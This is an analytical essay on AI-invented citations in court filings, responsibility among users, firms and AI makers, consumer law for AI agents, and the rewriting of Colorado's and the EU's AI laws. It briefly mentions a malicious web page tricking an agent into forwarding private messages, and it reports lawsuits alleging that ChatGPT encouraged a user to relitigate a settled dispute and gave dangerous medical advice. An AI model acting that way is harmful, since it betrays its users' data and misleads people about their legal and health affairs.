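In October 2026 Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in the database. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Judges occasionally make the same mistake. The updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives a worldwide count from April 2026 that includes 16 judges.

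In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the size of the lawyers' firms, which the database does not record, for 114 US cases decided by early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% had two to 25 lawyers. Only seven firms had more than 100 lawyers, and two of those had more than 1,000.

This looks like the gap between the clinic and the hospital group, and lack of resources surely explains some of the pattern. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the lawyers said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal rulings. But Pfefferkorn also describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If every firm were equally likely to file a fake citation, most of the firms caught would still be small. Showing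 that small firms are more careless would require knowing how many filings they make with AI's help.

### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how often AI-written legal filings contain hallucinations, at small firms or anywhere else. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the number of documented US incidents by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and gets one incident per 41,000 cases. Most of those cases probably involved no AI-written filing, so the figure doesn't show how risky it is to use AI to write one.

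Shah and Levy (2026) come closer to a useful denominator in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They ran an AI-text detector on 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, including complaints written by lawyers. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such detectors a suspect research method, but this one flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms seem rare. Complaints, which open a case, often cite few precedents, so even a perfect count of AI-written complaints would leave out most of the documents in which fake citations appear.

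The number of recorded cases also depends on who is looking. In simplified form,

recorded cases = A × e × d

where A is the number of filings written with AI, e is the share that contain invented material, and d is the chance that someone notices and a court writes about it. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 such filings and 1% of them contain a fake case. If courts record 60% of one group's errors and 20% of the other's, the database will show 60 cases against 20, although both groups were equally careless.

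It is hard to tell whether errors by lawyers or by people without lawyers are more likely to be recorded. Judges give extra attention to filings from people without lawyers, according to Shah and Levy, which should expose more of their errors. A large firm often faces an opponent who can afford to check every citation, but its lawyers may also find a mistake first and correct it before a judge writes about it. Charlotin's coverage is strongest for the United States because US court records are easier to search, so the database is a poor guide to which countries have the worst problem.

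Detection bias also makes the trend hard to read. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models for the fall and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment, in which eight versions of free ChatGPT wrote legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% in the earliest models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Models released since may well have brought it down again. Part of the apparent fall in cases could also come from errors that are harder to notice, such as a false quotation from a real case.

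Research on scientific papers shows how to measure a proper rate of fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study that checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, whether or not anyone had complained. The study found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Some may have come from deliberate fraud instead of AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) accounts for ordinary mistakes by measuring how many references matched no real work before language models existed, and counting only the excess since then. Courts could learn a lot by applying both methods to a random sample of filings, including those that nobody challenged.

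### User, firm and tool maker

Individual rulings are better evidence of who takes the blame. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court had appointed Steven Howe to represent a defendant who could not afford a lawyer. Howe had a staff member upload the case documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool sold with the legal database Westlaw, and then worked on the draft for six hours. His briefs cited real authorities but contained three invented quotations and misrepresented two rulings. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

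The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It did not penalize the maker of CoCounsel, which was not a party. It told lawyers to understand a tool's weaknesses even if the tool comes from a trusted company. The defendant, who had not chosen the tool, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

A large firm can sometimes avoid sanctions when its lawyers are punished for misusing AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner at Butler Snow used ChatGPT, and the firm's lawyers filed a motion with invented citations in an Alabama federal court. Judge Manasco removed three lawyers from the case and required them to give her order to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their other cases. She did not sanction the firm because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to ABA Journal's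 *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*. The opinion in *Johnson v. Dunn* also released two other lawyers without sanctions.

It seems fair to reward a firm for trying to prevent mistakes. But a solo lawyer has no separate firm, and an employed lawyer can still lose a case, a client and a reputation when the firm's precautions fail. In *Mata*, the judge penalized the firm as well, imposing $5,000 jointly on it and its two lawyers.

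Courts often seem more lenient with people who represent themselves. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges had not imposed large fines on them. Honesty also matters. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for failing to check an AI-written brief and for not being forthcoming about it afterwards.

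In one pending lawsuit, the insurer Nippon Life blames OpenAI for what a user did with ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's claim that ChatGPT encouraged Graciela Dela Torre to reopen a dispute she had already settled. Nippon Life alleges that she dismissed her lawyers and submitted more than 60 filings written by ChatGPT, one of which included a fabricated citation. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, assisting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool and can't have the knowledge or intent that such claims require. Nippon Life answers that the maker of a tool is responsible for it. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, claims based on intent will rarely succeed against AI providers, though product-defect claims might.

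### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. Much of the public discussion afterwards centred on the pilots' errors.

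Most lawyers fit this description poorly. Howe could have looked up every quotation before filing, and nobody made him use CoCounsel. People who represent themselves fit it better. Liu and colleagues note that they lack commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Free tools can help with the lack of databases, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes several from the non-profit Free Law Project, but someone who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to use them.

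Doctors who sign AI-written notes fall somewhere between the lawyer and the pilot. They were in the room, so they can often tell when a note includes a symptom the patient never mentioned. Professional guidance in Victoria and elsewhere leaves them with the duty to catch such errors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing boards, advised in 2024 that doctors remain accountable for how they use AI.

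At the 5.3% rate of potentially serious errors in the Davis pilot, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would encounter about one such error daily. If she caught 90% of them, she would still miss about one every two working weeks, or about 23 in a working year of 220 days. Most of these may never hurt anyone, but the guidance holds her responsible for each one, even though she checks quite well.

Whether a doctor who uses an AI scribe is in a moral crumple zone depends on what else she controls. The owner of a small practice can stop using the scribe or book fewer patients. An employed doctor may have neither option, particularly if the hospital bought the scribe to fit in more appointments. She has some legal protection, because employers in many countries must pay for their employees' negligence, but a complaint to the licensing body still names her.

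Courts seem to have decided very little about AI-written notes. When Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed the liability risks of health care AI in the United States, they had to rely largely on older cases about other software. The crumple zone is therefore a good description of employed doctors' responsibilities under the guidance, but not yet of how judges treat them.

### Giving an agent permission

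A doctor or lawyer can read an AI-written draft before using it. But by late 2026, consumer products such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse could act through the accounts a user connected to them, so users have to decide in advance, on their own, what the software may do. A hospital has a committee to make similar decisions about which tools its staff may use.

OpenAI set out a pattern for these decisions in July 2025, when it launched an earlier product called ChatGPT agent. Users chose which accounts to connect. The agent was supposed to ask before it did anything with real consequences, such as buying something, and users had to watch it during some sensitive tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI also trained it to refuse certain risky tasks, including bank transfers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, advised people to give the agent only the access a task required.

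That advice is as vague as the clinic's duty to use its scribe "appropriately". An agent booking a restaurant may need the user's calendar, but whether it also needs the email account in which friends discuss where to eat is less clear. Granting too little access makes the product less useful straight away, but a user who grants too much may never notice, or may find out when a malicious web page tricks the agent into forwarding a private message.

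Having an AI agent ask permission for each action is safer only if users read the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure isn't proof of carelessness. But someone who has approved many harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully.

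Most rules on mistaken purchases predate AI agents that can make payments. US law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost card quickly. A transfer generally does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop allowing that person's transfers. An AI agent is not a person, so a bank and its customer could disagree about whether this exception applies. A customer who connected the agent to the account and approved the payment would have a weak case whether or not it does.

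Contract law doesn't protect users much better. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The act lets people undo some mistakes they make with a seller's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. This helps someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but it is much less clear that it helps someone whose own agent orders 100 by mistake.

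Consumers in the EU have a simpler remedy, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If an AI agent buys the wrong thing, they don't have to prove whose mistake it was. The exceptions include hotel bookings for particular dates and goods made to order, and the buyer still has to notice the purchase in time.

### Whether people can spot the errors

Experiments suggest that users often can't recognise mistakes, even in their own field, yet all of these arrangements depend on their doing so. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 US primary care doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, and planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and the doctors submitted between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and the doctors may have taken less care than usual because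 the patients were imaginary.

Even trained users can follow bad AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received ChatGPT's advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half received it without errors. Doctors given the flawed advice averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. They were all free to ignore the advice, but many evidently followed it when it was wrong.

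Experts also miss errors outside the laboratory. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations that passed expert review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Reviewers probably concentrate on a paper's argument and seldom look up its references, so these misses may reflect how they spend their time more than what they know.

People without expertise have the added difficulty of asking the right question. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and had some of them consult a chatbot. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important symptoms, and some received a correct suggestion but didn't act on it. The models tested are now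 out of date, and newer ones may ask users better questions.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the same could happen in law. People who describe a problem in everyday words, or begin from a popular misconception, may get more invented answers, and the model may build on their mistake. This concern is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Some direct evidence comes from Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), who gave three chatbots the same questions along with short descriptions of the person asking. The answers tended to be less accurate for people described as less educated or less fluent in English. Such users could therefore face more errors and have fewer means of catching them, though the descriptions were invented and the models are old.

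Warnings help most when they are attached to specific answers. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with an AI system's help. When the system wrote "I'm not sure, but" before some of its answers, people relied on it less and answered more questions correctly, though they still followed some wrong advice. General warnings seem weaker. Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of new cases appeared after the American Bar Association published its formal opinion on AI in July 2024, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

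A user can also ask another AI system to check a brief. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked GPT-5, which had access to legal databases, to find them. It found 84% of the errors, including most of the false quotations. Its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and the share would be higher in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors. Newer models probably do better, but a self-represented person who receives ten warnings would still need a way to tell which are right.

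### Choosing one's own risks

Adults may still reasonably decide that a flawed tool is better than none. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes a father who used AI to draft lawsuits with his son. He speaks English as a second language, has no legal training, and calls AI "a game changer". Shah and Levy found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of federal civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a long-term average of about 11%. The mix of outcomes hardly changed, which suggests the new cases are not much weaker than the old ones. A rule that kept people without lawyers from using AI until they could check it like a lawyer would mostly keep them from bringing cases.

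This argument is strongest when the user understands the risk and is the one who would suffer. Being the one who would suffer is not enough by itself. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's dangerous medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he believed the advice was sound, he did not knowingly choose the risk.

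The argument also doesn't justify taking risks with other people. The defendant in *Farris* lost time because of his lawyer's choice, and a patient can suffer from a note the doctor barely read. Self-represented people also burden the courts, though usually without meaning to. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025 their cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in the first 180 days than before AI. Cases with lawyers also produced more entries each, so it would be unfair to blame only people who can't afford a lawyer.

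Proposed rules in two states would make signers' responsibility for the citations in a filing more explicit. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing vouch for its citations, quotations and accounts of rulings. The Texas rule would at least tell people who represent themselves that they need to check these things. But it would add to the work of the people with the least help, while an AI provider could remove most invented cases for all users by looking up every citation in a public database before showing it. This lookup would not have helped Howe, whose cases were real, so whoever signs a filing would still have to read the cases it cites.

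## How burdens changed the laws in Colorado and the EU

Organisations that find an AI rule too costly can obey it, ignore it or try to change it. In 2026 Colorado and the EU both rewrote their main AI laws before the heaviest duties had taken effect, partly because of complaints about the cost of complying. It is hard to tell how much those complaints mattered, because technology companies and the US government were also pressing for changes, and worries about competitiveness added to the pressure.

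### How a policy changes its own politics

In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies give people resources and incentives. People who receive a benefit often form groups to defend it. Policies also influence what people believe about government, though mostly when people can see an effect on their lives and trace it to a decision.

Mettler and Soss (2004) applied this to ordinary citizens, who learn from a policy whether officials will listen to them. In earlier interviews, Soss found that people on US cash welfare, whose caseworkers had wide discretion, often concluded that complaining was pointless and expected the same from government in general. People on disability insurance mostly did not. Vague AI guidance might have a similar effect. If a practice manager asks a regulator what "appropriately" means and is told only to use her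 judgement, she may not ask again.

Risk can also move to individuals without anyone openly deciding that it should. Jacob Hacker (2004), a political scientist, not the Hacker who interviewed firms about the AI Act, described how US employers replaced pensions that guaranteed an income with accounts that depend on the market. Workers took on the investment risk while the main public programmes stayed formally much the same. Hacker calls it "drift" when a rule stays the same but protects people less because the world has changed. Opponents of a programme can cause drift just by blocking updates, which attracts less attention than a cut. AI rules can drift too. If hospitals use AI for ten times as many decisions and the law still specifies no checks, patients bear more risk even though nobody voted for it.

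Policy feedback theory allows two opposite predictions about what deployers will lobby for. A clinic that has spent €20,000 working out its duty might press for a definite rule, such as a requirement to score fifty notes, or it might press for the duty to be repealed. Repeal saves more money, unless a court can still hold the clinic liable for a bad note. In that case the clinic may prefer a clear rule that it can show a judge it followed.

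Most small deployers probably won't lobby for clearer rules. In the earlier invented example, a definite rule saved each of 10,000 deployers €18,000. A clinic that raised the chance of getting that rule by a tenth of a percentage point would gain €18 on average, while all the deployers together would gain €180,000. An association can act for all of them, but it needs members and someone who reads draft regulations. Affected persons are in an even weaker position, because a job applicant rarely learns that they missed out on an interview because a check wasn't done.

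### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, required providers and deployers of high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and write impact assessments. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from both if they did not train the system on their own data, used it as the provider intended, and gave consumers access to any assessment the provider had made.

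Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a US privacy group. Legislators failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, they considered a shorter bill that would have made providers and deployers jointly liable for some violations. They could agree only to delay the act until 30 June 2026, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports.

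On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. It argued, among other things, that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague and that the act compelled speech. The US Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. It argued that the act compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to pause enforcement, which it did on 27 April.

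Legislators then replaced the act with Senate Bill 26-189. The House passed the bill by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it five days later. The table compares what the two acts require of deployers, based on the 2024 text and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Duty | 2024 act, 50 or more employees | 2024 act, fewer than 50 | 2026 act, any size |
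|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Notice that the deployer uses the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review on request | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If "commercially reasonable" |

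Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the 2026 act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits. Small deployers therefore lose their exemption, but the duties it covered no longer exist for anyone. A ten-person firm that ranks applicants with AI already owed them notices and explanations under the 2024 act, and it no longer has to work out what "reasonable care" means. A large employer gains more, because it can also drop the risk programme and the assessments. Much of the remaining work is fixed, such as writing the notice and training a reviewer, so it costs a small firm more per employee.

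Work has also moved to the applicant. Under the 2024 act, a large employer had to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. Now a rejected applicant has to read the explanation, ask which data the tool used, correct any mistakes and request a review. Applicants can correct a wrong job title but not the score. This resembles the risk shifts Hacker describes, except that legislators voted for it in public. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, so an employer remains liable for a biased tool, but someone has to discover the bias and sue.

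Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. That is a small budget for a law covering hiring, housing, lending and education across the state. From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought and how many organisations it gave time to comply.

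### What providers and organised sectors got

Senate Bill 26-189 gives some of the work to providers, who must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and how to monitor it. If the tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court divides the fault between provider and deployer. But the provider is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the tool as the provider intended, documented or marketed it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes a similar division in the draft Polis released in March.

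A provider that never tests its tool has few "known" limitations to disclose. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public whether providers should have to disclose that they had done no testing. Such a rule would help small employers, who could reject an untested tool without needing an expert to evaluate it.

Several sectors received their own arrangements. Lenders can use the notices that federal credit law already requires, if those notices contain the same information. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records. Insurers that follow Colorado's rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most health care organisations are exempt, except when they hire staff or use AI to decide who gets financial help. The invented clinic and hospital group would therefore owe patients little more than a general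 notice about advanced technologies. A small manufacturer that ranks applicants has no special arrangement.

Policy feedback theory would explain this by how well organised banks, insurers and hospitals are, since they have lobbyists and long experience with regulators. But unlike a manufacturer's hiring department, they also already follow other rules that can replace the new ones. Both explanations fit, and earlier policy is part of each.

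### When does a score influence a decision?

The 2026 act covers a tool only if it "materially influences" a decision. The tool's output must affect the outcome and be more than "de minimis" (too small to matter). The legislature let the attorney general clarify this test, and in August the Colorado Department of Law proposed two versions.

Suppose a recruiter reads an application, sees that the tool scored it 35 out of 100, and rejects it. Both versions presume that the score influenced the decision. Under the stricter version, the employer would have to show that the score played a trivial part or none, for example because the recruiter had recorded a judgement before seeing it. Under the looser version, the employer could show that the recruiter had studied substantial other information supporting rejection, understood it and was free to decide differently. A recruiter who saw the score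 first and then looked for reasons to agree might well pass the looser test.

The department chose the looser version in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, but wanted the department to stop presuming influence whenever the score and the decision agree. Crenshaw argued that the presumption penalises accuracy, because a competent reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. The objection is fair, but without the presumption the state would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and New York's experience suggests that few employers would then admit that the law covers them.

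The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the act. They were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October and do not appear to be final as of early December. The department has said that the attorney general will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complained that this promise is not binding and leaves the key words undefined. A small firm may not know about the promise, since the department made it in a cover letter to the draft.

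The lawsuit also depends on the final rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended all deadlines until it resolves a motion that xAI has not yet filed. According to the National Law Review, xAI has 28 days to file it after the state adopts final rules, and the court's order also covers rules under a replacement law. The new act removes the discrimination duties at the centre of the case, so xAI may have little left to challenge.

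### Clearer rules or fewer?

The "clearer" rules that business groups in Colorado asked for often covered less. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, told the attorney general that the act's broad language created uncertainty. It proposed a narrower threshold, closer to California's, which covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. xAI went further and cited vagueness as a reason to strike the law down.

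The Chamber's comments are a better test because the department had already written some definite rules. The interim draft would require deployers to name the sources of an applicant's data and, if other parties hold data the applicant requests, to list all of those parties within 15 days. The Chamber asked for broad categories instead of names, 45 days instead of 15, and a less prescriptive rule on human review. But it wanted precise enforcement rules, including a written definition of "repeated" violations and a guaranteed chance to fix mistakes.

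So the Chamber wanted clear limits on its members' liability but discretion over how they comply. This is a reasonable position for a business, and some of the definite rules would be hard to follow. For example, a ten-person firm probably can't trace where its vendor's data broker got its data. But the Chamber's position means neither prediction is quite right. Deployers seem to want rules that cost little to follow, and to want clarity only when it lowers that cost.

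The Chamber represents more than three million businesses of all sizes, including providers and deployers, so its letter doesn't show what small deployers in particular want. Some firms in Europe asked for templates and instructions, which fits the prediction about clearer rules better than the letter does, but they did so in research interviews with Philipp Hacker and colleagues rather than while bargaining over a draft.

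Reducing the duties in a law also doesn't guarantee less work. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warned that the August draft rules could require considerably more compliance systems than the Colorado statutes alone suggested. The rules could therefore bring back both the burden and the pressure for further changes.

### The EU gave relief first and clarity later

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in listed sensitive uses such as hiring. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028.

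EU lawmakers give their reasons in recitals, numbered paragraphs at the start of a law. In recital 2, they attribute "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities. Much of this burden arose because the centre missed its own deadline after setting one for everyone else. According to recital 40, keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs.

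The EU softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 for a different reason. Recital 8 says that a strict duty did not suit all organisations and particularly burdened smaller ones, citing "data" that it does not identify. Article 4 had applied since February 2025, so firms had at least some experience of it, whereas nobody had yet had to comply with the high-risk duties. This makes it the best example from Colorado or the EU of an AI duty that changed after organisations had been subject to it. Organisations must now only support the development of literacy, and the recital says the European Commission and national governments should help with training and materials. If they do, they will take over some of the work, but otherwise staff may get less training.

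Some amendments made the law clearer. The term "safety component" had confused firms since the Act was a draft. The new definition depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for convenience or efficiency are not safety components. As in Colorado, the clearer definition is also narrower.

Lawmakers loosened one rule. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for the plans that providers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The amendment replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can adapt their plans. Large providers may welcome the flexibility and small ones may have preferred a form to fill in, but a good voluntary template could suit both.

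Firms got relief immediately, while much of the promised guidance is still to come, because relief is easier to write. Lawmakers can postpone or weaken a duty in a sentence, but a clear rule takes research, and they risk blame if it proves wrong. If the guidance is late again, firms will have the same reason to ask for another delay in 2027.

### The cases for and against the EU's delay

Businesses had made their case publicly a year earlier. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Carrefour and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, complaining that EU rules were unclear and overlapping. Most of these companies mainly deploy AI, so the campaign did not come from AI developers alone. They were also very large, and none faced the problems of a small deployer such as a twelve-person clinic.

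A delay makes sense if the alternative is to comply twice. A manufacturer that built its checks in early 2026 without standards might have had to rebuild them when the standards arrived, and small manufacturers could least afford to do so. But firms that had prepared on time gained nothing from it, while competitors that had waited saved money. Policy feedback theory implies that both groups would prepare later next time.

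Civil-society groups objected that people would go without protection in the meantime. In November 2025, more than 120 organisations and trade unions signed a letter against the Commission's wider plans to simplify digital law, which also affected privacy. They called the plans the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history and said "simplification" was a misleading name for them. During the 16 months, an employer can use a tool to rank job applicants without meeting the Act's requirements for oversight or monitoring, although other laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

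The exemption for systems already on the market, which also covers later copies of the same model, strengthens the critics' case. It gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid redesigning an old tool even when a redesign would make it safer.

Opposition seems to have changed the final EU law. The Commission had proposed to replace firms' literacy duty with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage firms to train their staff. The final law keeps a duty on firms. The Commission also wanted to stop registering systems that providers exempt from the high-risk category. The EU's data protection authorities opposed this in January 2026, and the final law keeps a simplified registration. Outsiders will therefore be able to see who has claimed the exemption, which nobody can do for New York's hiring tools.

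### Lobbying, Washington and competition

Burdens on deployers are only one possible cause of these changes. Technology companies also lobbied heavily in both places. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year lobbying the EU. That figure covers all digital policy, so it does not measure spending on the AI Act or the effect of that spending.

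Colorado's new act helped providers by removing their duty of reasonable care. But it also makes them document limitations and share fault for discrimination, and it voids contracts that pass a provider's own liability for discrimination to the deployer. These provisions help deployers, and providers probably would not have included them if they had dictated the act. This suggests that deployers or their allies had some influence too.

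Federal pressure was strong but came late. A presidential order of December 2025 cited Colorado's act as an example of excessive regulation, according to the National Law Review, and xAI's lawsuit followed in April 2026. Polis had voiced reservations in 2024, and legislators had tried to amend the act throughout 2025. In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) already proposed to repeal and rewrite the whole act. The lawsuit therefore can't have started the rewrite, though it may have helped get it passed after two years of failure. The presidential order could have influenced the March draft.

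Competition between jurisdictions also mattered to the people involved. EU lawmakers mention competitiveness in recital 21, and business groups in Colorado repeatedly compared the state with California. But Colorado was not simply matching its rivals, since Zweifel-Keegan's comparison shows that its new act is broader than California's rules. California's rules exempt most small businesses and define covered tools much more narrowly. In some ways, though, they require more of the businesses they cover, which must generally offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human.

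The timing also raises a problem for policy feedback theory. Pierson's argument is about policies that already exist, but Colorado's act never took effect, so deployers were reacting to the costs they expected and whatever they had spent on preparing. Expected costs can influence politicians just as much, but nobody can check them against experience, and companies have an incentive to estimate them high. The Chamber complained that the Colorado Department of Law had published no figures on what the new rules would cost.

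Burdens probably explain much of the EU's delay, because the standards were missing regardless of lobbying. They also explain the literacy change reasonably well. In Colorado, expected burdens probably led lawmakers to consider the rewrite, but the evidence can't separate their effect from that of lobbying and federal pressure. Witness lists and written testimony from each hearing since 2024, sorted by the size and role of the organisation, would help separate them. If small deployers had mostly asked for instructions and large providers for repeal, the final act would show which group got what it wanted.

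### Who was organised

Technology companies, banks and other business groups pressed Colorado's attorney general at the October hearing to change the draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Affected persons were represented by professional advocates, rather than by groups that applicants and tenants had organised themselves. EPIC testified and submitted written comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. EPIC warned that deployers could use parts of the draft to avoid responsibility.

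A few individuals do take part. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* reproduces a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student in Texas, who asked for reasons specific to each decision and for records of what human reviewers considered. Applicants can hardly contest a rejection without knowing the reasons for it. But the process suits people who follow it closely. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that anyone in Colorado can request a cost-benefit analysis of a proposed rule, but only within five days of its publication.

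Individual users are less visible in both processes. The Colorado act directs the attorney general to consult consumer advocates, deployers, developers and sector regulators, but does not list the recruiters and loan officers who work with the tools. In the EU, trade unions signed the November letter and have seats on the European Economic and Social Committee, which gave its opinion on the amendment in March 2026. Unions and professional bodies can speak for employees who use AI at work, but someone who uses a chatbot at home to write a legal complaint has no obvious equivalent.

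The new Colorado act could change this a little. From January 2027, people who lose a job or a flat after a covered tool influenced the decision should receive a letter explaining what the tool did. Many will throw the letter away, but Pierson's argument implies that people need to see an effect and trace it to a cause before they can act on it politically. Until now, hardly any rejected applicants could do either.
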